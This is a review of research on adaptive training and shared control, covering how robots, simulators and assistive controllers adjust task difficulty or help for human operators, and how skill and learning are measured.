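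The simpler system revealed another problem with inferring skill from behavior. Its controller vibrated whenever it blocked an input, and some participants tried different inputs just to stop the vibration. This group put significantly more effort into the controls during training than either of the other groups. An observer might have mistaken the extra effort for poor flying, but it was partly a reaction to the system's help.

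### One skill score or five

A single score can also hide differences between an operator's abilities. *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control* (Lin, Byeon and Hwang, 2026) split drone flying into hovering, turning, moving in a straight line, changing altitude and slowing to a stop. A neural network trained to distinguish expert from novice flying scored each sub-skill from 0 to 1. The system set α to 0.9 for scores up to 0.3, 0.5 for scores above 0.3 and up to 0.7, and 0 for higher scores.

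All the pilots were simulated, with random noise and delays added to their controls. Three had uneven abilities. The table gives their average tracking error, with the average α in brackets.

| Sub-skill | No help | Help from one overall score | Help from five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 1.72 | 1.53 (0.40) | 0.98 (0.40) |
| Turning | 1.84 | 1.01 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.76) |
| Moving in a straight line | 1.70 | 0.51 (0.39) | 0.43 (0.56) |
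| Changing altitude | 3.11 | 3.12 (0.48) | 1.92 (0.67) |
| Slowing to a stop | 2.59 | 1.47 (0.31) | 1.12 (0.49) |

The five-score system had the smallest error throughout, but it gave more help in four of the five sub-skills, which could explain some or all of its advantage. Hovering is the fairest comparison because the average α was the same. The error in hovering was 36% smaller, but it varied so much between runs that even this result is uncertain.

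On the easiest course, the network couldn't distinguish experts from novices, so it gave everyone a neutral score of about 0.5. The rule then sets α to 0.5, even for a pilot who flies almost like an expert. A safer design might leave α unchanged when the score is uninformative.

*Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) models hand training by treating skill as a hidden quantity, the task and the help as inputs, and performance as a noisy result of all three. In principle, researchers can use such a model to estimate how much of the performance is due to the help, but they need varied data. If weak performers always get a lot of help and strong ones always get little, the effects of skill and help are hard to tell apart.

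### Mapping performance against challenge

An unassisted test is of little use for a person who cannot do the task alone. A stroke patient may score zero before and after a month of therapy, even if they now need much less help. Tolasa and Patoglu (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Pareto Optimization*, propose measuring the whole trade-off between performance and perceived challenge at different levels of help. Tolasa's master's thesis, *Bayesian Optimization Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (2024), describes the method and an experiment with 20 people.

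Participants held a force-feedback joystick in their non-dominant hand and used it to balance a pendulum on a cart for 25 seconds without touching the monsters on either side. A virtual spring helped by pulling the joystick toward the position an automatic controller would have chosen. A stiffer spring gave more help, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

After each game, the participant rated it as easy, moderate or hard, and said whether it was harder than the previous one. The computer used the scores and these answers to estimate how performance and perceived challenge varied with the level of help. It fitted a curve for each using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain the curve is at every point.

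The first few games used widely spread levels of help. For later games, the computer estimated performance and challenge optimistically at every level by adding a multiple of the uncertainty to each best guess. It discarded any level that another level beat on both estimates. From the rest, it chose the level with the largest product of the two uncertainties, because a game at that level would be the most informative.

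The final result is a Pareto front, the set of help levels for which no other level improves performance or challenge without reducing the other. For example, suppose 20% help gives a score of 0.4 and a challenge of 0.8, 60% gives 0.7 and 0.5, and 90% gives 0.7 and 0.2. The 20% and 60% levels are on the front, but 90% is not, because it makes the game less challenging than 60% does without improving the score.

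Ten games, which took about seven minutes, were enough to map the front. That is quick for a simulator, but training was only 20 games, so mapping before and after it doubled the number of games. People also learn while they play the mapping games. The method requires games with little or no help from the system, which would be dangerous in a real vehicle.

Tolasa and Patoglu describe three uses for the map, and the thesis has results for each:

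- **Choosing the help for training.** One group trained at help levels that gave 40–80% of each person's maximum performance and challenge. A control group started at 50% help, which fell by 10 points after two successes in a row and rose by 10 points after each failure. Unassisted scores rose by 37.5% in the first group and 36.7% in the control group, with no significant difference between them. The first group gained more when tested with help, especially at help levels between 40% and 90%, but the thesis gives no significance test for this.
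- **Tracking one person's progress.** One participant's score at their most challenging level rose from 0.30 to 0.55, and the challenge fell from hard to moderate. A weaker participant's worst score did not improve significantly. However, the point at which help made the game easier and raised the score moved from 70% to 50% help, which is progress that an unassisted test would have missed.
- **Comparing people.** One participant's front after training was slightly better than another's before training.

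The tracking results are the strongest evidence for the method. In training, the method worked about as well as a much simpler rule, at least for unassisted performance. The tests of improvement within each group probably overstate how certain the improvement is, because they seem to treat each game as a separate observation even though each person played several.

Perceived challenge is also an imperfect measure, because a person's idea of "hard" can change with experience. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026) uses a similar method to tune a leg exoskeleton but leaves open how the fronts change as users adapt to the device.

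### Measuring difficulty with Fitts's law

All of these methods work better if the researcher knows how difficult the task is. For reaching movements, Fitts's law provides a measure called the index of difficulty (ID), in bits:

ID = log₂(A/W + 1)

In Fitts' law, the index of difficulty (ID) depends on the distance to the target, A, and the target's width, W. In ordinary reaching, movement time rises linearly with ID. In *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) tested whether this still holds when a robot helps. Their 24 participants moved a robot arm between targets arranged in a ring, with α set to 0, 0.4 or 0.8. The four rings combined two distances with two target sizes.

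The researchers fitted the following model to the movement times, in seconds:

movement time = −0.28 + 0.54 × ID − 0.08 × α − 0.18 × α × ID

It accounts for 73.5% of the variation, and gives these times:

| Distance and target width | ID (bits) | α = 0 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8 cm, 2 cm | 2.79 | 1.23 s | 0.99 s | 0.76 s |
| 11.8 cm, 1 cm, or 23.6 cm, 2 cm | 3.68 | 1.71 s | 1.41 s | 1.11 s |
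| 23.6 cm, 1 cm | 4.62 | 2.22 s | 1.85 s | 1.49 s |

The last term in the model means that help saves more time on harder movements. Each extra bit of difficulty adds 0.54 seconds without help, but only 0.40 seconds at an α of 0.8.

The model also predicts the same time for different combinations of difficulty and help. For example, a time of 1.49 seconds could come from the hardest ring at an α of 0.8, or from an unassisted reach with an ID of about 3.3 bits. If the researcher knows both ID and α, the model gives an expected time, and someone who is consistently slower than that may be less skilled.

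However, ID no longer fully measures difficulty once the robot helps. Two of the rings had the same ID, and people took about equally long on both without help, but significantly different times with it. One likely reason is that the robot's speed did not depend on target size. It took 0.6 seconds to cover the short distance and 1.2 seconds to cover the long one. The fitted model cannot capture this difference because it uses only ID and α. People also moved their own hands faster when α was higher, so the help changed the operator's own movement as well as adding to it.

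### Workload and trust

Participants in the same experiment filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and other aspects of workload. They generally reported more workload for harder rings and less when α was higher. Raising α from 0 to 0.4 did not significantly change reported workload on the easiest ring, and neither did raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 on the other three. At an α of 0.4, reported workload was the same for every ring. Pan and colleagues suggest that a medium α might protect operators from changes in difficulty, but call this result preliminary.

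Trust in the robot rose with α. At an α of 0.8, trust was lower for harder rings, perhaps because people were less comfortable giving the robot so much control over precise movements. The robot always knew the right target and moved faster than an expert, so these results may not apply to a system that makes mistakes.

Pan and colleagues also suggest that task difficulty could serve as a real-time estimate of workload. That would be convenient, since a questionnaire interrupts the task and their pupil measurements failed because the eye tracker was badly calibrated. But an estimate based on the task alone would be the same for a novice and an expert, and for a rested operator and a tired one.

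α also cannot stand in for workload, since newly assisted people in *Affective Shared Autonomy* put in extra effort. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) uses one measure for how the operator and robot divide the subtasks and another, the NASA-TLX, for workload.

### Which features make a task hard

Most tasks are more complicated than reaching for a target. *Formalized Task Characterization for Human-Robot Autonomy Allocation* (Young, Miller and colleagues, 2019) broke object handling down into six features: movement along three axes and rotation about three axes. Twenty people used a joystick to make a robot arm perform 13 combinations of these features, both without help and with an α of 0.5.

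Without help, each rotation added about 16 to 19 seconds to a task, while each movement along an axis added about 3 to 8 seconds. Rotations also tended to raise reported workload more than movements did. The joystick may have caused part of this difficulty, because users had to press a button to switch between moving and rotating the object.

Help cut the average time from 57.7 to 26.0 seconds and the average workload score from 73.9 to 40.0, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. One task with two rotations went from 60.3 to 18.1 seconds, while the only task without rotation took 17.6 seconds without help and 17.5 with it. This fits the formula at the start of the section, in which help makes less difference to an easy task. However, lifting an object onto a shelf and rotating it about one axis took 49.8 seconds without help and 43.4 with it, which was not a significant improvement.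 This result does not fit the formula, and it shows that the same α can help a lot on one hard task and very little on another.

Features like these could make good triggers for help. A system that knows a rotation is coming can raise α before the operator struggles.

Some difficulties only become apparent during the task. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, looked for signs of difficulty in 20 people, eight with spinal cord injuries, who used a robot arm for household tasks such as pouring cereal. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with how difficult people found the task.

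| Measure | People with spinal cord injury | Uninjured people |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of inputs | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Switches between control modes | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of inputs | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Time taken | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Heart-rate variability | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

Most of the correlations were weaker for people with spinal cord injuries, so a trigger calibrated on uninjured volunteers could work less well for the people who need the arm. The smoothness of the arm's path was the best indicator in both groups, but these participants were working without help. A system that shares control also smooths the path, which hides some of the operator's struggle and makes it harder to tell whether the operator still needs help.

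## Training experiments that change the task

An instructor who can measure how much a trainee is struggling still has to decide how much struggle is useful. One influential answer, the challenge point framework that Guadagnoli and Lee proposed in 2004, distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Nominal difficulty depends only on the task, so touching a 2-centimeter target with a robot arm has the same nominal difficulty for everyone. Functional difficulty is how hard the task is for a particular person under particular practice conditions.

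According to the framework, people learn from the information that practice gives them. A very easy task gives them little new information, and a very hard one gives them more than they can take in, so learning peaks at an intermediate functional difficulty. As a person improves, the same task becomes functionally easier, so its nominal difficulty has to rise to keep learning at its peak.

This is an argument for adjusting the task to the trainee, but the framework gives no formula for where the peak lies. Without one, the framework is hard to refute, because a disappointing result could always mean the experimenter chose the wrong difficulty. It is easier to test whether people learn more when the difficulty depends on their performance than when it follows a sensible plan made in advance.

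### An experiment with 72 operators

Gaines obtained the clearest early result in favor of automatic adjustment, with a task in which operators had to keep a spot centered on a screen. They had a push-button under each thumb. One jolted the spot left and the other jolted it right, but the buttons swapped directions after every press. Beginners who pressed a button and saw the error grow tended to try the other one, which jolted the spot the same way again.

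Difficulty ran from 0 to 1. Raising it made the spot less stable and strengthened a disturbance that pushed the spot back and forth every 20 seconds. The same setting looked very different to a beginner and an expert:

| Difficulty | Skilled operator | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (low) | Keeps the spot within 5% of the center | The spot drifts slowly across the whole screen |
| 0.50 (high) | Keeps the spot within 25% of the center | The spot moves rapidly from side to side and stays a while at each edge |
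| 0.70 (very high) | Cannot always keep the spot off the edge | The spot races about |

Sixteen operators trained at a constant difficulty of 0.50 and 24 at a constant 0.25. For the other 32, the difficulty started at 0 and was then adjusted according to their error. Half of each group received instructions that explained the button swap, while the other half were told only the goal and which controls to use. Everyone trained for two 20-minute sessions, each ending with an unannounced four-minute test at 0.50. Gaines then gave three more tests, this time announced, at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.70.

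The operators who trained at a difficulty of 0.50 learned almost nothing, even though most of the tests were at that difficulty. Among the operators whose task difficulty was adjusted, 16 reached 0.50 or higher within 20 minutes, and 23 had done so within 40. The paper gives the size of this group as 36 when it reports these numbers and as 32 elsewhere, so the success rate within 40 minutes was either 64% or 72%. The groups add up to 72 operators only if this one had 32.

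How well the operators who trained at 0.25 performed depended mostly on whether they had been told about the button swap. Those who had not been told did about as badly as the high-difficulty group, while those who had been told performed much like the adjusted operators on most tests. The informed operators did slightly better than adjusted operators without the explanation on three of the five tests, but none of these differences was significant. Adjusted operators who had the explanation clearly outperformed them on the test at 0.25, even though the low group had practiced at that difficulty for 40 minutes.

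Gaines suggests that at 0.25 the spot moved slowly enough for operators to think through each press. At 0.50, knowing how the buttons worked helped little because operators had no time to apply that knowledge. The informed operators in that group wrote more than twice as many words on their questionnaires as the uninformed ones, apparently out of frustration.

These results fit the idea of functional difficulty fairly well. Informed operators who trained at 0.25 coped better with the test at 0.70 than operators who trained at 0.50, although 0.50 is nominally closer to 0.70. A level of 0.50 was too difficult for a beginner. The explanation also made 0.25 functionally easier, and the informed operators who trained at that level tended to rate the task's difficulty as "just right".

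Boredom or discouragement could have produced the same pattern. However, one of Gaines's computer programs also learned at low difficulty and with automatic adjustment, but not at high difficulty. Gaines chose this program from several because it resembled people, which weakens the evidence. The program stopped learning at a constant difficulty of about 0.3, so Gaines set the experiment's low condition just below that, at 0.25.

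The experiment had no group whose task got harder on a fixed schedule, so the operators whose difficulty was adjusted may have benefited because the task followed each person's progress, or just because it started easy and got harder.

### What to compare an adaptive group with

Unlike training at constant full difficulty, an adaptive schedule starts easier, exposes the trainee to a range of difficulties, and responds to the individual. A preset timetable can do the first two but not the third.

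Suppose people score 40 points on a final test after training at full difficulty, 58 after training in which difficulty rises on a preset schedule, and 60 after adaptive training. Adaptation adds only 2 points over the preset schedule, but it would appear to add 20 if the experiment compared it only with full-difficulty training. Adaptation will also look better than it is if the schedule raises difficulty too fast for most people to keep up.

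In a 1969 experiment that Lintern and Gopher describe in their review, Wood had an adaptive group practice tracking a moving target while the size of the target's movements changed to keep each person's error constant. Wood then used the median difficulty from each of the group's five sessions as a five-step timetable for training a second group. The second group did better than the adaptive group at all five difficulties on the final test.

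Kelley objected that a timetable based on an adaptive group was itself adaptive. Lintern and Gopher reject this because Kelley had defended the method as suited to the individual. They seem right that the test was fair. However, Wood needed the adaptive group to find the timetable, so automatic adjustment may help design a course even if later trainees do not need it.

The medians also smoothed out the changes in difficulty that adaptive trainees experienced, and this steadiness may have helped the second group. A yoked control group would remove this difference, because each member would get the same sequence of difficulties as one of the adaptive trainees. If the adaptive trainees still learned more, the timing of the changes would be the likely reason.

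Most of the other early studies were less informative, including several that people cited in support of adaptive training. Lintern and Gopher found a variety of problems:

- **Unequal practice.** In a 1961 experiment by Briggs, people who started on easier versions did better when they first reached the hard one. They had also had at least ten more practice trials than the people they were compared with, and their advantage disappeared after eight trials.
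- **Lost practice time.** In Hudson's studies, the spot could leave the screen until the experimenter reset it. This happened more at high difficulty, so the constant-difficulty group may have spent less time tracking.
- **A test that resembled one group's training.** Lowes and colleagues reported in 1968 that an adaptive group beat a group on a rising timetable. The final test was at a medium difficulty, which was close to the adaptive group's average during training.
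- **Too much practice.** Bancroft and Duva gave everyone 270 trials and found no reliable differences. The adaptive groups had reached the hardest version with more than 100 trials to go, so all the groups may have been close to their best by the end.

Two more usable comparisons gave adaptation little support. In Crooks's experiment, the adaptive groups whose task could also get easier needed more trials to reach the required standard than the group without adaptation, and the groups did not differ on later tests. In 1975, Gopher and colleagues compared seven adaptive schedules with fixed settings and found no reliable overall difference either just after training or about a week later. People who had trained with changing target speeds or control sensitivity did cope better in the first 15 seconds after a sudden change in the task. That could matter for operators whose conditions change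 without warning, but the advantage was gone a week later.

Lintern and Gopher accepted Gaines's experiment as clear evidence for adaptive training but doubted that its result would generalize. Working out when to press a swapping button is more of a puzzle than steering with a wheel or stick, which requires smooth and precisely timed movements. They concluded that the research as a whole had not shown whether adaptive training worked.

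Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. Lintern and Gopher distinguish tasks that people can eventually learn at full difficulty from tasks so hard that practice at full difficulty doesn't help them learn. Starting with an easier version can at best save time on the first kind, but it may be essential for the second. Gaines's task at 0.50 was of the second kind, at least within 40 minutes, whereas most of the other studies used tasks that people could learn without any adjustment.

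A later experiment, reported in *Automated Motor Skills Training Optimized for Individual Differences* (Williges and Williges, 1979), found a modest benefit from adaptive training even on a task that people could learn at full difficulty. In the experiment, 96 men learned to follow a target on a screen. Adaptive training took about as long as training at constant full difficulty, but the adaptive group did better on a final test that combined three levels of difficulty (p = 0.025). Williges and Williges suggest that practicing at several levels may have prepared the adaptive group for this test. If so, a preset schedule that covered the same levels might have worked just as well.

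### Effect sizes across studies

Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2013) meta-analyzed many such experiments in *Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies*. They concluded the opposite of what Wood found: raising the difficulty during training helps if the increases depend on the trainee's performance, but not if they come in fixed steps.

*Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014) gives updated figures from the same research program for the US Army. Plott and colleagues use two measures of performance on a test after training. The transfer ratio is the trained group's performance divided by the comparison group's, so 1.3 means the trained group did 30% better. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, so 0 means no difference.

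| Increasing-difficulty training | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 1.22 | 0.03 |
| Immediate test | 1.39 | 0.46 |
| Delayed test | 0.95 | −0.36 |
| Test about as difficult as the training | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| Test on a similar but different task | 0.70 | −0.56 |
| No instructor present | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| Instructor present | 0.89 | −0.48 |

The overall ratio suggests a benefit, but the overall g suggests almost none. Plott and colleagues could calculate 30 ratios but only 15 values of g, so the two results come from partly different data. They describe the overall effect as not significant in the text, but mark the ratio of 1.22 as significant in a summary table.

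The figures for the two kinds of schedule are more striking, with a 36% benefit for adaptive increases and a 23% disadvantage for fixed ones. The baseline for the 36% is unclear. Plott and colleagues say it is fixed increases, but it may be constant difficulty. If they are right, and the 23% is relative to constant difficulty, adaptive training would come out at 0.77 × 1.36 = 1.05, or only 5% better than constant difficulty. But ratios of 0.77 and 1.05 cannot average 1.22.

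All these figures are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats several results from one experiment as if they were independent. The average deficit of 23% shows that the fixed schedules researchers used worked poorly, but a schedule chosen as carefully as Wood's might work better.

The same research team ran its own comparison of constant, fixed-schedule and adaptive difficulty, which Plott and colleagues summarize. Trainees planned on paper which uncrewed vehicles to send to which areas. One group always worked on hard scenarios, and another moved from easy to hard on a fixed schedule. Two adaptive groups moved up or down in difficulty according to the quality of their plans, one starting from the easiest level and the other from the hardest. They moved two levels instead of one if they had considered especially many or few factors.

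Constant high difficulty worked best. The group trained this way made better plans than the fixed-schedule group on the second unfamiliar test scenario, and it finished training soonest. The adaptive group that started easy took about 2.3 times as long to train, and the one that started hard took 2.9 times as long. On the first test scenario, the adaptive groups considered fewer factors than the fixed-schedule group. This is only one experiment, but the task is close to what someone who supervises several drones might do. Trainees could take their time over a hard scenario, which was not possible with Gaines's racing spot.

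### Choosing what to make easier

Studies may also disagree because they made the task easier in different ways. In a simulator for steering a large ship, for example, a designer could make the ship respond instantly to the wheel or could reduce the wind. If the ship responds instantly, the trainee learns to turn the wheel at the moment the ship should turn. That is too late on a real ship, so the trainee has to unlearn the habit. With less wind, the trainee learns the same corrections that a windy day requires, but needs fewer of them.

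Lintern and Gopher argue that changing how a vehicle responds is a poor way to adjust difficulty, because the same view on the screen then calls for a different action from one session to the next. Earlier experiments supported them, since practice with a simpler control response often prepared people less well for the real one than equal practice with the real one did. The evidence on changing the disturbance was mixed, although they considered this approach more promising in theory.

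Practicing an easier version of a task can improve performance on the real task, but by less than practicing the real task for the same amount of time. If an hour on the easy version raises a beginner's score on the real task from 20 to 35, but an hour on the real task would raise it to 45, the beginner is better off spending the hour on the real task.

Another way to make a task easier is to practice its parts separately. Plott and colleagues report that people who trained this way later performed the whole task 13% worse on average than people who practiced the whole task. Performance was 29% worse when people had to do the parts at the same time, but no worse when the parts came one after another. A likely reason is that separate practice does not teach people to divide their attention. Keeping the task whole but asking trainees to emphasize different parts of it in turn worked much better,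 with a 27% benefit (g = 0.74).

Separate practice can still help when people move from a simulator to a real machine. In another of the team's experiments, people learned to drive a small ground robot by remote control while looking for vehicles and identifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Practicing these skills separately in a simulator prepared them for the real robot about as well as practicing them together. One group also practiced the separate skills again in the live environment, including three short drives that took an average of 97 seconds. In the later test scenarios, this group had fewer collisions and spent 46% less time on the robot than the other groups. The extra practice time may explain some of that gain, but Plott and colleagues argue that it does not explain all of it.

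### Why performance during training can mislead

Scores during training are a poor way to compare these methods, because an adaptive rule keeps error roughly constant however much people improve. Williges and Williges point out that trainees cannot judge their own progress from their errors for the same reason. A group kept at constant high difficulty will also make more errors than an adaptive group working on an easier version of the task, regardless of how much each has learned.

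Even tests at the same difficulty can give misleading results if they come straight after training. At the end of the second session, Gaines tested operators at a difficulty of 0.50 without telling them, then gave them a questionnaire and an announced test at the same difficulty. Only four of the 32 operators who had trained with adjusted difficulty did worse the second time, and the group improved markedly. They had not practiced between the tests, so the first had underestimated their ability. Gaines suggests that they had been tired from working at a high difficulty, or had not been trying their hardest. In the high-difficulty group, however, 12 of the 16 did worse on the second test, perhaps because the announcement put them under stress.

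Carolan, McDermott and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the Impact of Training on Performance*, note that practice with complete guidance, immediate correction and little variation tends to help people while they are learning, but can harm their performance on new problems. In one of the experiments that Plott and colleagues summarize, people learned to use a control interface for simulated uncrewed vehicles. Those who explored the interface took longer to train than those who followed a trainer's directions, but they did better on unfamiliar tasks and retained more six weeks later.

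A fair comparison therefore needs to give all groups the same test, without difficulty adjustment, some time after training, and preferably another test on a somewhat different task. Gaines had no opportunity to measure long-term retention. In the combined figures, increasing difficulty shows a benefit on immediate tests but not on delayed ones. That result rests on few data, but it is a serious problem for the idea that adjusting difficulty produces lasting skill.

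### Fitting the method to the person

Two training methods can produce the same average result even when individual students do much better with one than the other. Williges and Williges tested this with 120 students who learned the target-following task either at constant full difficulty or with adaptive training. They used equations based on earlier tests to predict how long each student would need under each method. They then assigned some students to the method with the shorter predicted time, some to the method with the longer one, and others to a method chosen at random.

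Neither method was reliably faster overall, but students who got the method that suited them trained in 47% less time than those assigned at random, and in 53% less time than those who got the wrong one. The 47% figure is probably too high. Random assignment gives about half the students the right method, so the random group's average time should fall midway between the other two groups' averages, which would make the saving about 36%. That would still be a large saving in training time, but it isn't evidence of better retention.

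More recent work fits the adjustment rule itself to the person. In *Personalized Model-Driven Adaptive Task Facilitates Visuomotor Skill Learning*, Tian, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained people to control fingertip force precisely. They fitted a mathematical model to each person's behavior during the task and used it to set the rule, which adjusted difficulty based on several measures of performance. The learning rate was 19% in this group, compared with 8% in a group whose task did not use a personal model.

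The model-based group also reported more flow, a state of absorption in a task that is neither too easy nor too hard, and physiological recordings were consistent with this. Tian and colleagues believe that flow improved the learning, but people may also become more absorbed in a task because they are getting better at it. The experiment had only two groups, so it shows that one way of adjusting difficulty produced faster learning than another, but not whether a well-chosen timetable would have done as well.

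## Training experiments that change the system's help

An instructor can also keep the task the same and vary how much the system helps. Byeon and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The adult steadies the bike, lets the child take over whenever it is safe, and does less as the child improves. If the adult never lets go, the child may stay upright without learning to balance.

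### The guidance hypothesis

According to the guidance hypothesis, people who receive guidance on every attempt come to depend on it. They do well while the guidance lasts and badly once it stops, because they have learned to follow it rather than to notice and correct their own errors. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite reported support for the hypothesis in a 1994 study of physical guidance. This dependence differs from slacking, because a learner can push as hard as ever and still rely on the system for the direction.

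Under the blending rule, help can hide how much a beginner has improved. In the earlier steering example, with α at 0.8, a beginner who commanded 2 degrees in a 10-degree bend fell short by only 1.6 degrees. If the beginner commands 6 degrees on the next attempt, the shortfall drops to 0.8 degrees, a change that a gust of wind could easily mask. Without help, the shortfall would drop from 8 degrees to 4, which is much easier to notice.

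Li, Patoğlu and O'Malley (2009), in *Negative efficacy of fixed gain error reducing shared control for training*, had people practice hitting targets in a virtual environment over a month. One group practiced without help. Two other groups spent different amounts of their practice with a controller that pushed to reduce their error, always with the same strength for a given error. At the end of the month, both of these groups performed worse without help than the group that had never had it.

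These researchers had no obvious reason to favor a negative result. Three years earlier, in *Shared Control for Training in Virtual Environments*, Li, Patoglu and O'Malley (2006) had tried to explain why this kind of help improved training. They suspected that it worked by demonstrating a good strategy early on, but concluded that demonstration could not account for all of the benefit.

The 2009 result fits the guidance hypothesis only partly. If dependence comes from having guidance on every attempt, shorter exposure should do less harm, but both amounts were harmful. The harm may also have occurred because the controller's force changed how the task behaved, so people spent part of the month practicing a slightly different task.

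### When constant help does no harm

Constant help had better results in other experiments. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction*, by Kathleen Fitzsimons and colleagues, cites several in which robots that guided people through correct movements produced moderately better results than unassisted practice. Guidance seems to work best when the task is hard relative to the learner's skill. In a 2010 experiment on a timing task, for example, Milot and colleagues found that guidance suited less skilled people, while more skilled people benefited from a robot that exaggerated their errors. This fits the idea of functional difficulty, since a beginner who fails completely learns little from the failure.

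Losey, Blumenschein and colleagues (2019), in *Improving short-term retention after robotic training by leveraging fixed-gain controllers*, found an advantage for help that stays constant. Participants moved a handle 8 centimeters to a target without seeing their hand. The cursor on the screen moved at an angle of 30 degrees to the hand, so they had to learn to aim off to one side. The robot acted like a spring between the hand and the correct path, in one of four ways:

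| Training condition | Spring stiffness |
|---|---|
| No help | 0 |
| Constant assistance | +20 newtons per meter, which pulls toward the path |
| Constant resistance | −20 newtons per meter, which pushes away from the path |
| Assist-as-needed | Rises by 3 after a miss and falls by 1 after a hit, between −20 and +20 |

The assist-as-needed rule is designed to produce about 75% hits, like the earlier example of a rule with three-to-one steps. If someone keeps hitting the target, its help can turn into resistance.

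After 140 training movements, Losey and colleagues removed the robot's force and told participants every movement was correct, whatever they did. People who had trained with a constant spring kept to the learned direction better than those who had trained with no help or assist-as-needed. The researchers conclude that a robot should be challenging but consistent.

This result is a useful warning that adaptive help is not automatically better, but it is weak evidence about dependence on strong guidance. The spring's force was only 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams, when the hand was a centimeter off the path. The constant and adaptive springs were also tested in separate experiments, each with its own no-help group, so the comparison between them is indirect. Participants were told that every movement was correct, so the test measured whether a new habit persisted, whereas a driver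 who loses a lane-keeping system also has to notice and correct errors.

### Blocking wrong inputs

Fitzsimons and colleagues built a controller that checks the learner's input about 60 times a second and either lets it through or cancels it with an equal and opposite force, without ever showing the learner what to do.

Participants sat with their left arm strapped to a robot and moved it from side to side to drive a cart on a screen. A pendulum hung from the cart, and they had 30 seconds to swing it upright and keep it there for as long as possible. When the robot canceled a push, the cart continued at its current speed. Participants had no incentive to slack off, since they made no progress if they did nothing, and they failed if they kept pushing at the wrong moments.

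The researchers tried two rules for accepting a push. Under the lenient rule, the computer looked one second ahead and accepted any push that a good controller could still correct for in that time. Under the strict rule, it accepted a push only if the controller would have pushed in the same direction.

The lenient rule produced some learning within a single session. All 28 participants made three sets of 30 attempts. The controller helped 18 of them during the middle set, and nobody had help in the first or last. From the first set to the last, the group that had help improved significantly more than the other group on three of four measures, including the time needed to get the pendulum upright. The groups did not differ in how long they kept it upright.

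In the experiment with the strict rule, the help raised the success rate from 35% to 79% while it was on. A week later, the experiment tested whether the 20 people who had practiced with help did better alone than the 13 who had practiced without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they balanced the pendulum or how quickly they got it upright. The group that had practiced with help had a slightly smaller average error, 0.621 against 0.629, on a scale where 1 is the error of someone who never moves. It also kept the pendulum near upright for more of the time.

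Even these small differences are uncertain, because the tests that found them treated 990 attempts by only 33 people as independent. In an analysis that accounted for this, the overall difference between the groups was not significant on any measure. There was some sign that the trained group began the second session better and the others caught up by the end. Such a head start could still help an operator who suddenly has to work alone, but it is not evidence of greater skill in the long run.

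The experiments also had no group that trained with ordinary guidance, so they don't show whether blocking wrong inputs is better than blending. They do suggest that blocking is at least as good as practicing alone.

### Overriding only costly mistakes

Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, propose a system that sometimes replaces the operator's action with an expert's. This can help when canceling a bad input would not be enough, such as when a car is already heading for a ditch. Their goal, which they call learning-compatible performance support, is to help with the task in a way that also lets the operator learn it or stay in practice.

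Their rule, called Stochastic Q Bumpers, depends on how much a mistake is likely to cost:

expected loss = value of the expert's action − value of the operator's action

The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total reward the system expects if someone takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards. The system does nothing if the expected loss is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it may override the operator, with a probability proportional to the loss.

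Suppose the threshold is 10 points and each point of loss adds one percentage point to the probability of an override. The expert's steering is worth 90 points. A driver who turns in slightly late chooses an action worth 85. The loss of 5 is below the threshold, so the system doesn't intervene and the driver sees the car run a little wide. A driver who steers toward the ditch chooses an action worth 30, a loss of 60, so the system overrides with a probability of 60%.

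That leaves a 40% chance that a serious mistake goes through. The system decides again moments later, however, and if the loss stays at 60, the chance that the mistake gets through three decisions in a row is only about 6%. The driver may feel the start of a skid without ending up in the ditch. On a real road, a designer would probably want the system to always override once the loss is large enough.

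Unlike the rules that Kelley and Gaines studied, this rule can act before an error shows up in performance. But it shares a weakness with the lenient rule for the pendulum. Its calculation assumes perfect control afterwards, so it treats a swerve that an expert could easily recover from as a minor mistake, even if a beginner could not recover. The system then has to catch the problem at a later decision.

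Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning, along with a high level of support, in several tasks, including complex flight control. However, their method assumes that the learner improves like a Q-learning program, which estimates each action's value and revises the estimate after every result, and people may learn quite differently. The system also needs good estimates of the value of every action in every situation. A computer can work these out for a simple game, but this is much harder for a car in traffic.

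### Handing back one control at a time

Two later methods are based on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what the same learner can do with help. Like the challenge point framework, this concept favors an intermediate level of difficulty, but it also suggests a way to find that level by checking where help improves performance.

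Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, used this idea to coach beginners in a racing simulator. Their method, Z-COACH, first divides an expert's lap into segments and estimates how relevant each of eight skills is to each segment. A human coach's remarks to a student driver, such as "off the gas here", help to give the skills meanings that people can understand. For the coaching, the researchers used only three skills: steering, braking and throttle control.

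Each participant then went through five stages:

1. The participant drives two laps alone.
2. The participant drives two laps with strong help, at an α of 0.8 for all three controls.
3. The participant drives one more lap alone.
4. The participant practices for five minutes. For those who receive coaching, the system sets α to 0 for the control that the comparison has picked out and keeps it at 0.8 for the other two.
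5. The participant drives three laps alone as a test.

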